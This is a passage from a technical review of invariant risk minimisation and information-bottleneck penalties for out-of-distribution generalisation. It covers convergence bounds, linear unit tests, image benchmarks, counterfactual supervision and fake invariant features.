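$$\frac{dx}{dt} = 2p\left(e^{-x} - 2\gamma x\right), \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = 2(1-p)\left(e^{-y} - 2\gamma y\right).$$

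The majority's score still moves faster, initially nine times as fast when $p = 0.9$. But it stops at $x^*$, and the minority's score catches up. Close to $x^*$, the remaining distance shrinks exponentially.

Ahuja and colleagues state the result as a pair of bounds. IB-ERM brings the ratio of spurious to invariant weight down to $\varepsilon$ within a time of

$$T = \frac{x^*}{2(1-p)\varepsilon},$$

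while the ratio for ERM at that time is still at least

$$\frac{\ln\frac{1+2p}{3-2p}}{\ln(1+T)}.$$

For $p = 0.9$, $\gamma = 0.58$ and $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the reported ratio is at most 0.001 for IB-ERM and at least 0.09 for ERM.

These bounds understate the difference. At time $T$, which is about 2,600, the exact solution for ERM gives a ratio of 0.15. Solving the equations for IB-ERM shows that its ratio reaches 0.001 at a time of about 17, when ERM's ratio is still 0.40.

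For very weak penalties, however, the bound is wrong, because the proof drops a factor that shrinks with $\gamma$. With $\gamma = 0.00001$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the formula gives a time of about 433, but IB-ERM's ratio is still about 0.19 at that time. The penalty hardly affects training until the scores come close to their distant target, so until then IB-ERM behaves like ERM. An engineer who weakens the penalty to get more confident predictions therefore loses some of the speedup.

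The analysis covers the variance penalty without the IRMv1 penalty. Ahuja and colleagues ran gradient descent with both penalties on the binary example but left for future work a proof of how fast the combination converges.

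## What do the experiments say about the two causes?

The experiments give some support to both explanations of IRM's failures, a faulty method and an insufficient principle. When the invariant features are fully informative, a bottleneck penalty usually helps more than an invariance penalty, as expected if invariance is insufficient. But the clearest of these results come from datasets on which ERM should also succeed with enough data and training. Results are much noisier on the datasets where ERM and IRM can, in theory, fail.

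### Two penalties, on or off

Ahuja and colleagues compared four methods, which form a grid:

| | No bottleneck penalty | Bottleneck penalty |
|---|---|---|
| No invariance penalty | ERM | IB-ERM |
| Invariance penalty | IRM | IB-IRM |

IRM here means IRMv1, and the bottleneck penalty is the variance of the output or of a hidden layer. Ahuja and colleagues expected, based on their theorems, that the bottleneck would matter when the invariant features are fully informative and the invariance penalty would matter when they are partially informative.

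The grid does not fully separate the two explanations, because none of the four methods solves the IRM problem exactly. If IRMv1 fails where IB-ERM succeeds, a better approximation to the constraint might have succeeded too. IB-ERM could also succeed because it trains faster. In the binary example, the variance penalty greatly speeds up gradient descent, but ERM eventually finds the right classifier as well.

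We can tell these cases apart by checking whether the test data contain combinations of invariant and spurious values that never occur in training. If there are none and the invariant features are fully informative, ERM and IRM should both succeed in the limit, so a failure points to limited data or incomplete training.

### The linear unit tests

*Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery* (Aubin, Słowik and colleagues, 2021) proposed three small problems for evaluating methods like IRM. Each has five invariant and five spurious features and 10,000 examples per environment, with three environments by default. Each also has a scrambled version, which multiplies the input by a random rotation matrix so that no coordinate is purely invariant or purely spurious.

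- The regression test has partially informative invariant features. The input contains causes and effects of the label, and the noise level is 0.1, 1.5 and 2 in the three environments.
- The cow-camel test has fully informative invariant features. Each animal feature averages 0.01 for cows and $-0.01$ for camels, while each background feature averages 1 for grass and $-1$ for sand. The usual background accompanies the animal in 95%, 97% and 99% of examples.
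- The small-margin test has partially informative invariant features. Each invariant feature averages 0.1 for one class and $-0.1$ for the other. The spurious features separate the classes much more widely, but in a different random direction in each environment.

The test data come from the same environments as the training data, but with the spurious features shuffled across examples so that they no longer predict the label. Aubin and colleagues also trained the oracle on shuffled data. For each method, they tried 20 random settings and kept the one with the lowest error on unshuffled validation data. They repeated the whole procedure 50 times.

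Ahuja and colleagues followed this protocol and added the two bottleneck methods. The table gives the mean squared error for the regression test and the share of misclassified examples for the others, with standard deviations.

| Test | Environments | ERM | IB-ERM | IRM | IB-IRM | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | 3 | 13.36 ± 1.49 | 12.96 ± 1.30 | 11.15 ± 0.71 | 11.68 ± 0.90 | 10.42 ± 0.16 |
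| Regression | 6 | 33.74 ± 60.18 | 32.03 ± 57.05 | 23.04 ± 40.64 | 25.66 ± 45.96 | 22.21 ± 39.25 |
| Cow-camel | 3 | 0.42 ± 0.01 | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 0.45 ± 0.00 | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 0.00 ± 0.00 |
| Cow-camel, scrambled | 3 | 0.45 ± 0.01 | 0.00 ± 0.01 | 0.45 ± 0.01 | 0.06 ± 0.12 | 0.00 ± 0.00 |
| Cow-camel | 6 | 0.37 ± 0.06 | 0.02 ± 0.05 | 0.46 ± 0.01 | 0.43 ± 0.11 | 0.00 ± 0.00 |
| Cow-camel, scrambled | 6 | 0.46 ± 0.01 | 0.02 ± 0.06 | 0.46 ± 0.01 | 0.45 ± 0.10 | 0.00 ± 0.00 |
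| Small-margin | 3 | 0.48 ± 0.07 | 0.49 ± 0.06 | 0.48 ± 0.07 | 0.48 ± 0.07 | 0.01 ± 0.00 |
| Small-margin | 6 | 0.33 ± 0.18 | 0.26 ± 0.20 | 0.14 ± 0.18 | 0.19 ± 0.19 | 0.01 ± 0.00 |

Scrambling made little difference on the regression and small-margin tests.

The regression results fit the theory well. With three environments, the invariance penalty removed 75% of the gap between ERM and the oracle, while the bottleneck penalty alone removed 14%. IB-IRM did slightly worse than IRM, perhaps because a variance penalty shrinks all the weights when the loss is squared error. With six environments, the methods rank in the same order, but their errors vary widely because the added environments can have much noisier labels. The oracle's errors vary about as much, so the variation comes mainly from the data.

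### What went wrong in the cow-camel test?

In the cow-camel test, the invariance penalty achieves nothing and the bottleneck penalty solves the problem. The theorem on the failure of ERM and IRM does not explain this result, although the result looks like the best evidence for an insufficient principle. The theorem concerns classifiers that make no avoidable errors in training and fail only when the background takes new values. Shuffling creates no new values, and cows on sand and camels on grass both occur in training, though rarely.

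One can work out what IRM learned from its errors. In the first environment, 30% of the animals are cows and 32% of the backgrounds are grass. After shuffling, a classifier that follows the background is wrong on

$$0.32 \times 0.7 + 0.68 \times 0.3 \approx 43\%$$

of the examples. The same calculation gives 50% and 42% in the other two environments. Aubin and colleagues measured exactly these errors for IRM, so it had learned to follow the background and practically ignore the animal.

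On the unshuffled training data, such a classifier misclassifies about 3% of examples, although a classifier that makes no errors exists. IRM therefore failed because optimisation did not reach the minimum training error. ERM, whose test error was almost as high, failed for the same reason.

The likely cause is the small scale of the animal features. With weights of 1 on the five background features, a typical score is 5 or $-5$. The animal features need weights of 100 to produce the same score. Aubin and colleagues designed the test this way and note that such large weights are difficult to reach with gradient descent and under most forms of regularisation.

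A variance penalty makes the task easier because it keeps the best scores small. As in the binary example, the best score is the same whether or not the background matches the animal, so the best background weight is zero. With logistic loss, a penalty weight $\gamma$ of 0.5 and no noise within each class, the best score is about 0.4. The animal weights then need to reach only about 8, and the penalty discourages large background weights while they grow.

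With six environments, adding the IRMv1 penalty to IB-ERM, which gives IB-IRM, raised the error from 0.02 to 0.43. This result is evidence against IB-IRM. The exact invariance constraint is harmless here in theory, because every classifier without errors satisfies it. Setting the penalty's weight to zero turns IB-IRM back into IB-ERM, so a search that included weights close enough to zero should have found a good classifier. One possible reason for the failure is that IB-IRM had two penalty weights to tune with the same 20 trials.

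Aubin and colleagues also tried two other invariance methods on the cow-camel test with three environments. AND-mask updates the model only in directions where most environments' gradients have the same sign, and inter-environmental gradient alignment (IGA) penalises differences between those gradients. Both had errors of 42% to 50% in every environment, no better than IRMv1, so the problem was not specific to that method. As the number of environments rose, IGA improved greatly on the unscrambled version of the test but not on the scrambled one.

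### What the small-margin test adds

With three environments, all four methods in the grid did little better than guessing on the small-margin test. This matches the theory, since three environments are too few for five spurious dimensions. With six environments, the IRM constraint should rule out the spurious features.

The paper's stated noise level, which affects how hard this test is, does not match its oracle result. Aubin and colleagues give the features' noise a variance of 0.1, but the best classifier using only the invariant features would then have an error of about 24%. A standard deviation of 0.1 would give an error of about 1%, which matches the oracle's.

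IRM's error fell to 0.14 with six environments. With 50 repetitions per average, the standard error is about 0.025, so IRM's advantage over ERM's 0.33 is unlikely to be due to chance, though the difference between IRM and IB-IRM could be. IRM was still far from the oracle, and the large spread in its error suggests that it solved the problem in some repetitions and failed in others.

*Provable Domain Generalization via Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (Wang, Si and colleagues, 2022) shows that a different algorithm can find the invariant features in this kind of problem without IRM's difficult optimisation. The algorithm computes the average input of one class in each environment. With unlimited data, these averages differ only because the spurious features differ, so any direction in which they do not vary contains only invariant features. The algorithm keeps those directions and runs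 ERM on them.

Like IRM, this algorithm needs one more environment than there are spurious dimensions, but it is guaranteed to reach the best solution. Wang, Si and colleagues report that it outperforms IRM on the linear unit tests. This supports the view that IRM itself is at fault when the invariant features are partially informative. A second version, which uses variances, can work with two environments, but only if the spread of the spurious features differs between them. That spread is constant in the small-margin test, so its guarantee does not apply there.

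### Turning each penalty on separately

Ahuja and colleagues also ran an ablation in six environments, switching the method's components on and off to see what each contributes. The invariance penalty alone helped most on the regression test, and the bottleneck penalty helped most on the cow-camel test. Both results agree with their theory.

Both penalties helped on the small-margin test, although the theory doesn't clearly explain why the bottleneck would. In the main results, adding the bottleneck lowered ERM's error from 0.33 to 0.26 but raised IRM's from 0.14 to 0.19. Neither change is large compared with the variation between repetitions.

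### Results on images

The image experiments use four datasets. Two contain coloured digits, one in the ten-class covariate-shift version and the other in the original anti-causal version. Terra Incognita contains camera-trap pictures from four sites in the American Southwest, with nine classes of animal and one for empty pictures. COCO on colours places objects from ten classes on coloured backgrounds, and each class has its own usual colour, which appears in 80% of its training pictures. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

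| Dataset | Invariant features | ERM | IB-ERM | IRM | IB-IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate-shift digits | Fully informative | 60.3 ± 1.2 | 71.8 ± 0.7 | 61.5 ± 1.5 | 71.8 ± 0.7 |
| Anti-causal digits | Partially informative | 16.8 ± 0.8 | 50.2 ± 0.5 | 67.0 ± 1.7 | 67.7 ± 1.8 |
| Terra Incognita | Assumed fully informative | 49.8 ± 4.4 | 56.4 ± 2.1 | 54.6 ± 1.3 | 54.1 ± 2.0 |
| COCO on colours | Assumed fully informative | 22.7 ± 1.0 | 31.7 ± 2.4 | 18.5 ± 10.2 | 25.1 ± 1.0 |

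An oracle reached 99.0% on the covariate-shift digits and 70.4% on the anti-causal digits.

The expected pattern is clearest on the covariate-shift digits, where the bottleneck adds 10 to 12 percentage points with or without the invariance penalty, and the penalty adds almost nothing. IB-ERM still falls 27 points short of the oracle on these digits, although Ahuja and colleagues write that it performs close to the oracle when the invariant features are fully informative. Their claim does hold on the cow-camel test.

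On the anti-causal digits, IB-ERM's accuracy is 33 points higher than ERM's, but at 50.2% it is no better than guessing between two classes of nearly equal size. The bottleneck probably removed all the information, including the shape. Ahuja and colleagues searched 25 evenly spaced penalty weights for IB-ERM, from 0.1 to 18,000, so the second-smallest was already about 750. They chose among these weights using test-like data, on which a constant prediction beats a classifier that follows the colour.

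IB-IRM did as well as IRM on these digits, which supports the claim that adding a bottleneck need not lose the benefit of invariance. The result is weak evidence that the bottleneck itself helps, because the search allowed IB-IRM to combine a strong invariance penalty with a bottleneck weight of only 0.1.

Ahuja and colleagues also placed the penalty differently in their experiments than in the theory. The theorems limit the entropy of the output, but on both sets of digits the researchers found it much more effective to penalise the layer before the output. On Terra Incognita, they penalised 2,048 features from a pretrained network and measured their variance within each environment.

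### Do the test combinations already occur in training?

The theorem that ERM and IRM fail requires test backgrounds outside the training support. Only two of the five datasets classed as fully or partially informative classification problems with separate backgrounds or colours meet this condition:

| Dataset | What changes at test | Are the test combinations new? |
|---|---|---|
| Cow-camel test | Backgrounds shuffled | No |
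| Covariate-shift digits | Colours random | No |
| Anti-causal digits | Colour correlation reversed | No |
| Terra Incognita | New camera site | Yes |
| COCO on colours | New background colours | Yes |

For the covariate-shift digits, the second training environment contains 20,000 images, 10% of them coloured at random. That gives about 200 randomly coloured images per digit, or 20 for each combination of digit and colour. A 7 therefore appears in its usual colour about 3,800 times in training and in each other colour about 20 times. At test time, every colour is equally likely.

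Since every combination occurs in training, ERM should learn to classify the digits correctly with enough data and training. Both ERM and IRM came close to doing so on the two-class version when Ahuja, Wang and colleagues increased the number of images.

The ten-class experiment trained for only 2,000 steps with batches of 128 images. The oracle learned the shapes in that time, but the other methods had an easier feature available. Their low accuracy is therefore better explained by the small number of counterexamples and the short training run than by a flaw in the invariance principle. The gain from the bottleneck is still useful to an engineer with limited data.

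This reasoning does not apply to the anti-causal digits, where using the colour lowers the training error.

COCO on colours comes closest to testing the theorem, because the test colours never occur in training while the objects presumably look much the same in both. Adding the bottleneck to ERM raised accuracy by 9 points, while adding the invariance penalty to ERM lowered it. Even so, IB-ERM misclassified more than two thirds of the pictures.

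The test images in Terra Incognita also have new backgrounds, because the cameras are fixed and the test site is not among the training sites. But other things change too, including the mix of species, so removing the influence of the background would probably not be enough to solve the problem, just as cropping the images was not enough in the study by Beery and colleagues.

### How much weight can the photograph results bear?

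For Terra Incognita, Ahuja and colleagues tested on one of the four sites and averaged over three random seeds. IB-ERM beat ERM by 6.6 points, which is about the sum of the two reported spreads. It beat IRM by only 1.8 points, too little to show that the bottleneck works better than invariance. Adding the bottleneck to IRM did not help.

Ahuja and colleagues did not tune the penalties on COCO. They used four seeds and raised the weight of each penalty gradually to 1 over the first 200 passes through the data, so the comparison uses two arbitrary penalty strengths. IRM's spread of 10.2 points shows that its training was unstable. They suggest that better tuning would help IB-IRM put more weight on the bottleneck, which is plausible, but this experiment did not test it.

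Both datasets are also only assumed to be fully informative. If the annotators sometimes relied on the background, the results would not test the fully informative case.

### Choosing the penalty without test data

For the anti-causal digits, Ahuja and colleagues chose the penalty weights using labelled images from the test distribution, as in the original IRM experiment. They used 2,500 of these images, compared with 50,000 for training. When they used validation images from the training distribution instead, all four methods had accuracies between 16% and 19%, and larger validation sets did not help.

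The reason is that colour predicts the label better than shape does in the training distribution, so validation there favours weak penalties.

When the invariant features are fully informative, validation favours models that use the shape instead of the colour. On the covariate-shift training data, following the colour gives an accuracy of about 95.5%, while the shape allows almost 100%. Tuning on training-like or test-like data therefore made little difference on these digits, with IB-ERM at 71.8% and 71.7% respectively.

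This weakens the recommendation to use IB-IRM when an engineer doesn't know which case applies. IB-IRM can represent a good solution in both cases, but ordinary validation may choose the wrong penalty weights when the invariant features are partially informative. The engineer then needs either data from the test distribution or another reason to use a strong invariance penalty.

IRM can beat ERM even with validation on training data. All the linear unit tests used this kind of validation, and IRM beat ERM on the regression test. IRM also beat ERM on the anti-causal digits when Ahuja, Wang and colleagues searched only strong penalties.

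### Later checks of the 2021 results

Ahuja and colleagues published these scores in 2021, and some later comparisons reused them rather than repeating the experiments. *Conditional entropy minimization principle for learning domain invariant representation features* (2022) takes its numbers for all four methods from their paper. It adds a method that beats the best of the four by almost 14 points on the covariate-shift digits, but none of the methods it compares works well on the anti-causal digits.

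Li, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *Invariant Information Bottleneck for Domain Generalization*, report partly different results for the covariate-shift digits:

| Method | Ahuja and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 60.27 ± 1.21 | 11.16 ± 0.31 |
| IRM | 61.49 ± 1.45 | 57.98 ± 0.86 |
| IB-ERM | 71.80 ± 0.69 | 58.47 ± 0.86 |
| IB-IRM | 71.79 ± 0.70 | 71.79 ± 0.70 |

The two IB-IRM entries are identical, including the spread, so Li and colleagues probably copied that figure. Their ERM accuracy is close to the 10% expected from a classifier that follows the colour, whereas ERM in the 2021 experiment clearly learned something about the shapes. The size of ERM's failure therefore depends heavily on training details.

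The comparison between the penalties also changes in Li and colleagues' results, where the invariance penalty improves ERM about as much as the bottleneck does. This contradicts the simple pattern in which only the bottleneck matters for fully informative features, but it is compatible with the theory. The colour is always right in one training environment and wrong on about 9% of images in the other, so IRMv1 can penalise a classifier that follows only the colour.

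The paper's own method penalises both the mutual information between the input and the representation (the bottleneck part) and any information that the environment adds about the label once the representation is known (the invariance part). The bottleneck part alone reached 69.5%, the invariance part alone 66.9%, and the combination 74.2% with a spread of 4.8. The invariance part alone did 9 points better than IRMv1 in the same comparison. This suggests that enforcing invariance better can help even when the invariant features are fully informative, though other differences between the methods may have contributed.

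Deng and Jia ran the four methods on a related linear classification test without label noise. With three environments, ERM and IRM both had an error of 0.45, while IB-ERM and IB-IRM made no errors. With six, the error was 0.46 for ERM and IRM, 0.10 ± 0.16 for IB-ERM and 0.30 ± 0.20 for IB-IRM. The bottleneck again helped, and IB-IRM again got much worse with more environments. IB-ERM also made no errors with a single environment, which fits the theory that the bottleneck needs no environment labels.

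Some of the original failures may be due to poor tuning. In *Enhancing Unit-tests for Invariance Discovery*, De Bartolomeis, Orvieto and Parascandolo found that established algorithms could solve one of the linear unit tests with better settings. They also proposed a harder set of tests, on which AND-mask did best of the algorithms they tried.

Other work points to faults in IRMv1 itself. Xiao and Madhyastha (2021), in *A call for better unit testing for invariant risk minimisation*, showed that small changes to the optimal regressor can make IRMv1 unstable and cause it to generalise worse than ERM. Yoshida and Slavakis (2025) concluded that IRMv1 does not reliably achieve invariance.

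These findings strengthen the case against the method, but they do not show how an exact IRM solution would perform on photographs with new backgrounds. A direct test would have to enforce the constraint much more closely than IRMv1 does, train to the lowest achievable error, and then change the backgrounds. If the classifier failed while one with a bottleneck succeeded, limited training would no longer be a plausible explanation for the failure.

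## When does the information bottleneck itself fail?

The information bottleneck favours the features with the lowest entropy among those that predict the training labels well enough. It selects the wrong features when a spurious feature predicts the labels by itself and has lower entropy than the invariant features. Deng and Jia constructed two small examples of this failure. IB-IRM does no better than guessing in one and gets every test example wrong in the other. The training data alone do not show which feature is spurious, so a remedy needs extra information or a further assumption.

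### Two examples where the simpler feature is spurious

Both examples have two training environments, one invariant feature $Z_{inv}$ and one spurious feature $Z_{spu}$. The label has no noise and is 1 when $Z_{inv}$ is positive.

In the constant-background example, each environment has a single background, as if one camera site had photographed only camels and another only cows. $Z_{spu}$ is always $-2$ in the first environment and 2 in the second. $Z_{inv}$ equals $Z_{spu}$ plus noise that is $-1$ or 1 with equal probability.

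In the two-valued example, both labels occur in both environments. $Z_{inv}$ takes six values with equal probability, while $Z_{spu}$ takes only one value for each label.

| | Constant background | Two-valued background |
|---|---|---|
| $Z_{inv}$ in training | $-3$ or $-1$, then 1 or 3 | $-4$, $-3$, $-2$, 2, 3 or 4 |
| $Z_{spu}$ in training | $-2$, then 2 | $-1$ or 1, then $-0.5$ or 0.5 |
| Entropy of $Z_{inv}$ in each environment | 1 bit | 2.58 bits |
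| Entropy of $Z_{spu}$ in each environment | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Test environment | $Z_{spu} = 1$, $Z_{inv}$ is $-1$ or 3 | $Z_{spu}$ is $-1$ for label 1 and 1 for label 0 |
| Test error of a classifier that uses $Z_{spu}$ | 50% | 100% |

In both examples, the sign of $Z_{spu}$ gives the right label for every training input. A classifier that uses it satisfies the IRM constraint under 0-1 loss and has the lowest entropy, so IB-IRM selects it. Measuring entropy on the pooled data would not help, because $Z_{spu}$ would still have the lower entropy (1 bit against 2 in the constant-background example, and 2 bits against 2.58 in the two-valued one).

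In both examples, the invariant features satisfy the IB-IRM theorem's support overlap condition, but the condition on spurious features fails. Ahuja and colleagues assumed that $Z_{spu}$ is a multiple of $Z_{inv}$ plus independent, varying noise with mean zero. In the constant-background example, $Z_{spu}$ does not vary within an environment, so the noise would have to be a constant $-2$ or 2. In the two-valued example, $Z_{spu}$ depends on the sign of $Z_{inv}$ but not on its size, so subtracting a multiple of $Z_{inv}$ never leaves an independent remainder.

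Under the theorem's assumption, using the spurious feature always adds noise to the score. In these examples, using it reduces the score's variation, because $Z_{inv}$ also varies with an example's distance from the boundary, which does not affect the label. Something similar could happen with photographs, since a cow's outline changes with its pose while a green background may look much the same in every picture.

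Low entropy is therefore not a reliable sign of invariance. *Towards Understanding Variants of Invariant Risk Minimization through the Lens of Calibration* (2024) reports results that support the bottleneck and attributes them to low entropy's tendency to remove spurious features. That explanation holds only if the spurious features add entropy.

The variance penalty that replaces entropy in practice fails less severely in the two-valued example. Suppose every training score must have the correct sign and be at least 1 away from zero. The variance is 2.42 for a classifier with weight 0.5 on $Z_{inv}$ alone and 2.5 for one with weight 2 on $Z_{spu}$ alone. A classifier with weight 0.3 on $Z_{inv}$ and 0.8 on $Z_{spu}$ has the lowest variance, 2.35. It misclassifies the third of test examples where $Z_{inv}$ is $-2$ or 2.

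### How common could such features be?

Deng and Jia generalise the examples to a theorem. It states that ERM, IRM, IB-ERM and IB-IRM all fail if a linear rule based on the spurious features separates the labels across all training environments and the invariant features have higher entropy than the spurious ones in each environment. For ERM and IRM, failure means only that the wrong classifier is among the solutions, whereas in the two examples the bottleneck methods select it over the correct one.

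The theorem is too strong when there are several invariant features, because it compares the features' joint entropy, while the bottleneck measures the entropy of the representation. Suppose two invariant features vary widely but always add up to 1 for one label and $-1$ for the other. If the labels are equally common, their sum has an entropy of 1 bit. If the spurious feature is 1 for one label and equally likely to be $-1$ or $-2$ for the other, its entropy is 1.5 bits, so the bottleneck selects the invariant sum.

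Spurious features that separate the labels may be common in high dimensions. If each environment has one background per label, ten environments with two labels give only 20 distinct backgrounds. A linear rule can separate 20 points in general position in 20 dimensions, whatever their labels. Deng and Jia checked this with random points in 100 to 10,000 dimensions, using as many points as dimensions. A linear classifier fitted random labels without error in all 100 runs.

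Real backgrounds vary more than this. If a cow and a camel appear in front of the same background, no rule based on the background alone can label both correctly. Camera traps should produce many such pairs, because the camera does not move. The failure is more likely in a dataset where each class has its own backgrounds, with either no exceptions or so few that a classifier can mislabel them and stay within the error threshold.

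### Would a non-linear representation help?

The examples assume a linear representation, which has to keep all six values of $Z_{inv}$ to use that feature. A non-linear representation could keep only the sign of $Z_{inv}$, which has the same entropy as $Z_{spu}$ in both examples. This entropy is 1 bit in each environment of the two-valued example, and 0 bits in the constant-background example because the sign is constant within each environment.

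Non-linearity therefore removes the preference for the spurious feature but does not create one for the invariant feature. The same holds for any task with clean labels because a flexible network can round its score inside the representation, as in the earlier binary example. Every rule without training errors can then reach the same minimum entropy, that of the labels, whichever features it uses.

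Invariance does not distinguish between these rules, because all of them are optimal in every training environment. The bottleneck can distinguish between classifiers only because representations are restricted to be linear, but in the two examples this restriction makes it choose the wrong one. Engineers who use deep networks therefore depend partly on which functions the network learns easily, which the theorem does not describe.

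### Asking a person about altered inputs

One way to find out whether a feature matters is to change it and ask whether the label changes. Deng and Jia built this into an algorithm called the counterfactual supervision-based information bottleneck (CSIB):

1. Run IB-ERM to find a linear representation with low training error and low entropy.
2. Use a singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into perpendicular directions, to separate the input directions that the representation uses from those it ignores.
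3. Make two altered copies of one training example. Set the used directions to a large negative number in one copy and a large positive number in the other, and leave the ignored directions unchanged.
4. Ask a person to label both copies.
5. If the labels differ, keep the representation. If they are the same, delete the used directions from the input and start again.

In the two-valued example, IB-ERM selects $Z_{spu}$. The algorithm makes two copies of an input, one with $Z_{spu}$ set to a large negative number and one with it set to a large positive number. The sign of $Z_{inv}$ doesn't change, so both copies have the same label and the algorithm deletes $Z_{spu}$. It then finds $Z_{inv}$. Altering $Z_{inv}$ in the same way gives the two copies different labels, so the algorithm stops.

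Each failed round removes at least one spurious dimension, so with five spurious dimensions the algorithm needs at most six rounds and twelve labels. The guarantee holds even with a single training environment, because the person's answers replace the comparison between environments. The guarantee requires bounded, strictly separable invariant features and the weaker support condition that Deng and Jia use in place of support overlap.

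The guarantee also depends on an assumption that the proof uses but the theorem doesn't state, that the matrix mixing the latent features into the input is orthogonal, meaning that it only rotates or reflects them. Suppose instead that the input consists of $x_1 = z_{inv}$ and $x_2 = z_{inv} + z_{spu}$. A representation that extracts $z_{spu}$ computes $x_2 - x_1$. Changing the input along that direction also changes $x_1$, and therefore the true label. The two copies then have different labels, and the algorithm keeps the spurious feature.

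The person must also label the altered inputs by the true rule. If their answers had the same 25% noise as the training labels in the coloured digits, the comparison between two copies would be wrong 37.5% of the time. In photographs, pushing a learned direction to an extreme value may make the animal unrecognisable. Deng and Jia list the need for this extra supervision as a limitation.

### What counterfactual supervision achieved

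Deng and Jia tested the algorithm on larger versions of their two examples, with five invariant and five spurious features. The table gives the share of test examples that each method misclassified, using three training environments and ten random settings per method.

| Test | ERM | IRM | IB-ERM | IB-IRM | CSIB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant background, extended | 0.13 ± 0.07 | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 0.50 ± 0.00 | 0.33 ± 0.04 | 0.00 ± 0.00 |
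| The same, scrambled | 0.50 ± 0.00 | 0.14 ± 0.20 | 0.50 ± 0.00 | 0.34 ± 0.01 | 0.00 ± 0.00 |
| Two-valued background, extended | 0.17 ± 0.04 | 0.02 ± 0.00 | 0.50 ± 0.01 | 0.43 ± 0.08 | 0.01 ± 0.00 |
| The same, scrambled | 0.17 ± 0.04 | 0.02 ± 0.00 | 0.50 ± 0.00 | 0.36 ± 0.18 | 0.01 ± 0.00 |

CSIB solved all four tests. The scrambled versions mix the features by a rotation, so they meet the orthogonality condition. With a single environment, CSIB's error was also at most 0.02 on these tests.

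IRM's results are more surprising, because it did almost as well on three of the tests without any human answers. Adding a bottleneck raised its error from 0.00 to 0.33 on one test and from 0.02 to 0.43 on another. The wrong classifier is a valid solution for IRM too, but the training procedure usually found a better one. In the extended two-valued test, the invariant features have a much larger margin than the spurious ones, which helps ordinary gradient descent, but the bottleneck counteracts this advantage.

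Tuning made a large difference. IRM's error on the unscrambled constant-background test was 0.50 with three random settings instead of ten. Deng and Jia chose among settings using 20 test samples, which would not be available for an unseen environment.

They also tested the methods on the original coloured digits with noisy labels. Test accuracy was 9.9% for ERM and IB-ERM, 20.4% for IRM, 43.8% for IB-IRM and 60.0% for CSIB. The human answers clearly helped, though a classifier that used only the shape could have reached 75%. The comparison probably understates IRM's accuracy, which was about 67% in the original experiment.

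### Fake invariant features

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Diagnosing and Rectifying Fake OOD Invariance*, studied a different kind of spurious feature. They call a feature fake invariant if it meets two conditions:

- Given the invariant features and the fake one together, the label does not depend on the environment.
- Given the fake feature alone, the label does depend on the environment.

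The redundant copy of $X_{inv}$ from the earlier binary examples meets both conditions if its error rate varies between environments, but a feature that copies the noisy label does not meet the first condition.

Chen and colleagues conclude that fake invariant features belong to the fully informative case. They confuse two failures when they attribute the problem to having too few environments. More environments can expose a combination of spurious features that only looks stable, but they can't expose a redundant copy of $X_{inv}$.

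The definition also excludes the spurious feature in the two-valued example. Its sign determines the label in both training environments, so the label does not depend on the environment once the feature is known. The feature therefore appears invariant even without the real invariant features.

This difference matters for Li and colleagues' method, which combines a bottleneck with an invariance penalty. They justify the bottleneck by considering classifiers limited to one feature. They argue that an ordinary spurious feature then violates the invariance constraint, and that a feature that only appears invariant has a higher training error than the truly invariant one. The second claim fails in the two-valued example, because the spurious feature there has zero training error.

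Chen and colleagues claim that the method also fails for fake invariant features. Their proof shows only that some representation containing part of the fake features scores at least as well as one containing all the invariant and fake features. It does not make the comparison that matters, between that representation and the invariant features alone. The proof also assumes that any mixture of invariant and fake features makes the label independent of the environment. This is false for a fake feature by itself, under their own definition.

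### Separating real from fake by what is left over

Chen and colleagues' remedy uses conditional mutual information, which measures how much information one variable gives about another when a third is known. Fake features add no information about the label once the invariant features are known, but invariant features still add information when only the fake ones are known.

The method first trains an invariant representation in the usual way, using environment labels. A small second network then gives each feature a weight between 0 and 1, which divides the representation into a selected part $Z$ and a remainder $R$. Training minimises

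$$H(Y \mid Z) - \lambda H(Y \mid R).$$

The selected features should predict the label well, and the remaining features should predict it badly. Suppose noise flips 25% of the labels, and the copy of $X_{inv}$ is wrong 10% of the time on average. With $\lambda = 1$, the objective has these values:

| Selected | $H(Y \mid Z)$ | $H(Y \mid R)$ | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| $X_{inv}$ | 0.81 | 0.88 | $-0.07$ |
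| The copy | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.07 |
| Both | 0.81 | 1 | $-0.19$ |

The objective ranks $X_{inv}$ above its copy, but it ranks selecting both above either one alone, because an empty remainder has no predictive power. Chen and colleagues recognise this problem and add a reward for mutual information between the selected and remaining features. In the example, $X_{inv}$ and its copy share 0.53 bits, so a reward weight above about 0.22 makes $X_{inv}$ the best choice.

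This remedy assumes that the first stage has removed all ordinary spurious features and placed the real and fake invariant features in separate coordinates. It also requires the real ones to contain information that the fake ones lack. In the two-valued example, either feature alone determines the label, so comparing what each adds gives no reason to prefer $Z_{inv}$.

To test the method, Chen and colleagues combined coloured digits with a second picture. The colour follows the digit, so it is a fake invariant feature. The second picture follows a noisy version of the label, so it is an ordinary spurious feature. The table gives accuracy in per cent for the version that uses small CIFAR-10 photographs as the second picture. InvRat is an invariance method that compares a predictor using only the features with one that also uses the environment. IIB, from Li and colleagues, adds a bottleneck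 to InvRat.

| Method | Only the colour shifts | Colour and picture both shift |
|---|---|---|
| IRM | 53.4 | 50.1 |
| IRM with a bottleneck | 70.4 | 59.7 |
| InvRat | 65.8 | 60.9 |
| InvRat with feature selection | 69.2 | 64.4 |
| IIB | 69.4 | 66.2 |
| IIB with feature selection | 70.5 | 68.4 |

Feature selection improved both methods, but when only the colour shifted, the bottleneck alone raised IRM's accuracy by 17 points, almost to the level of the best method. This contradicts the claim that a bottleneck cannot remove fake invariant features, and agrees with the earlier calculation in which the bottleneck removed the redundant copy.

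The evidence has weaknesses. The tables omit the spread between repetitions, and four of the seven methods have identical in-distribution accuracies, to two decimal places, on two different datasets. On five standard image benchmarks, feature selection raised IIB's average accuracy from 63.4% to 64.4%, compared with 61.6% for ERM. Without that spread, it is hard to tell whether the one-point gain comes from removing fake features.

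### When the input mixes the features non-linearly

All the guarantees for the bottleneck assume that a linear map can recover the invariant features from the input. A simple non-linear mixture removes this possibility:

$$x_1 = z_{inv} + z_{spu}^2, \qquad x_2 = z_{spu}.$$

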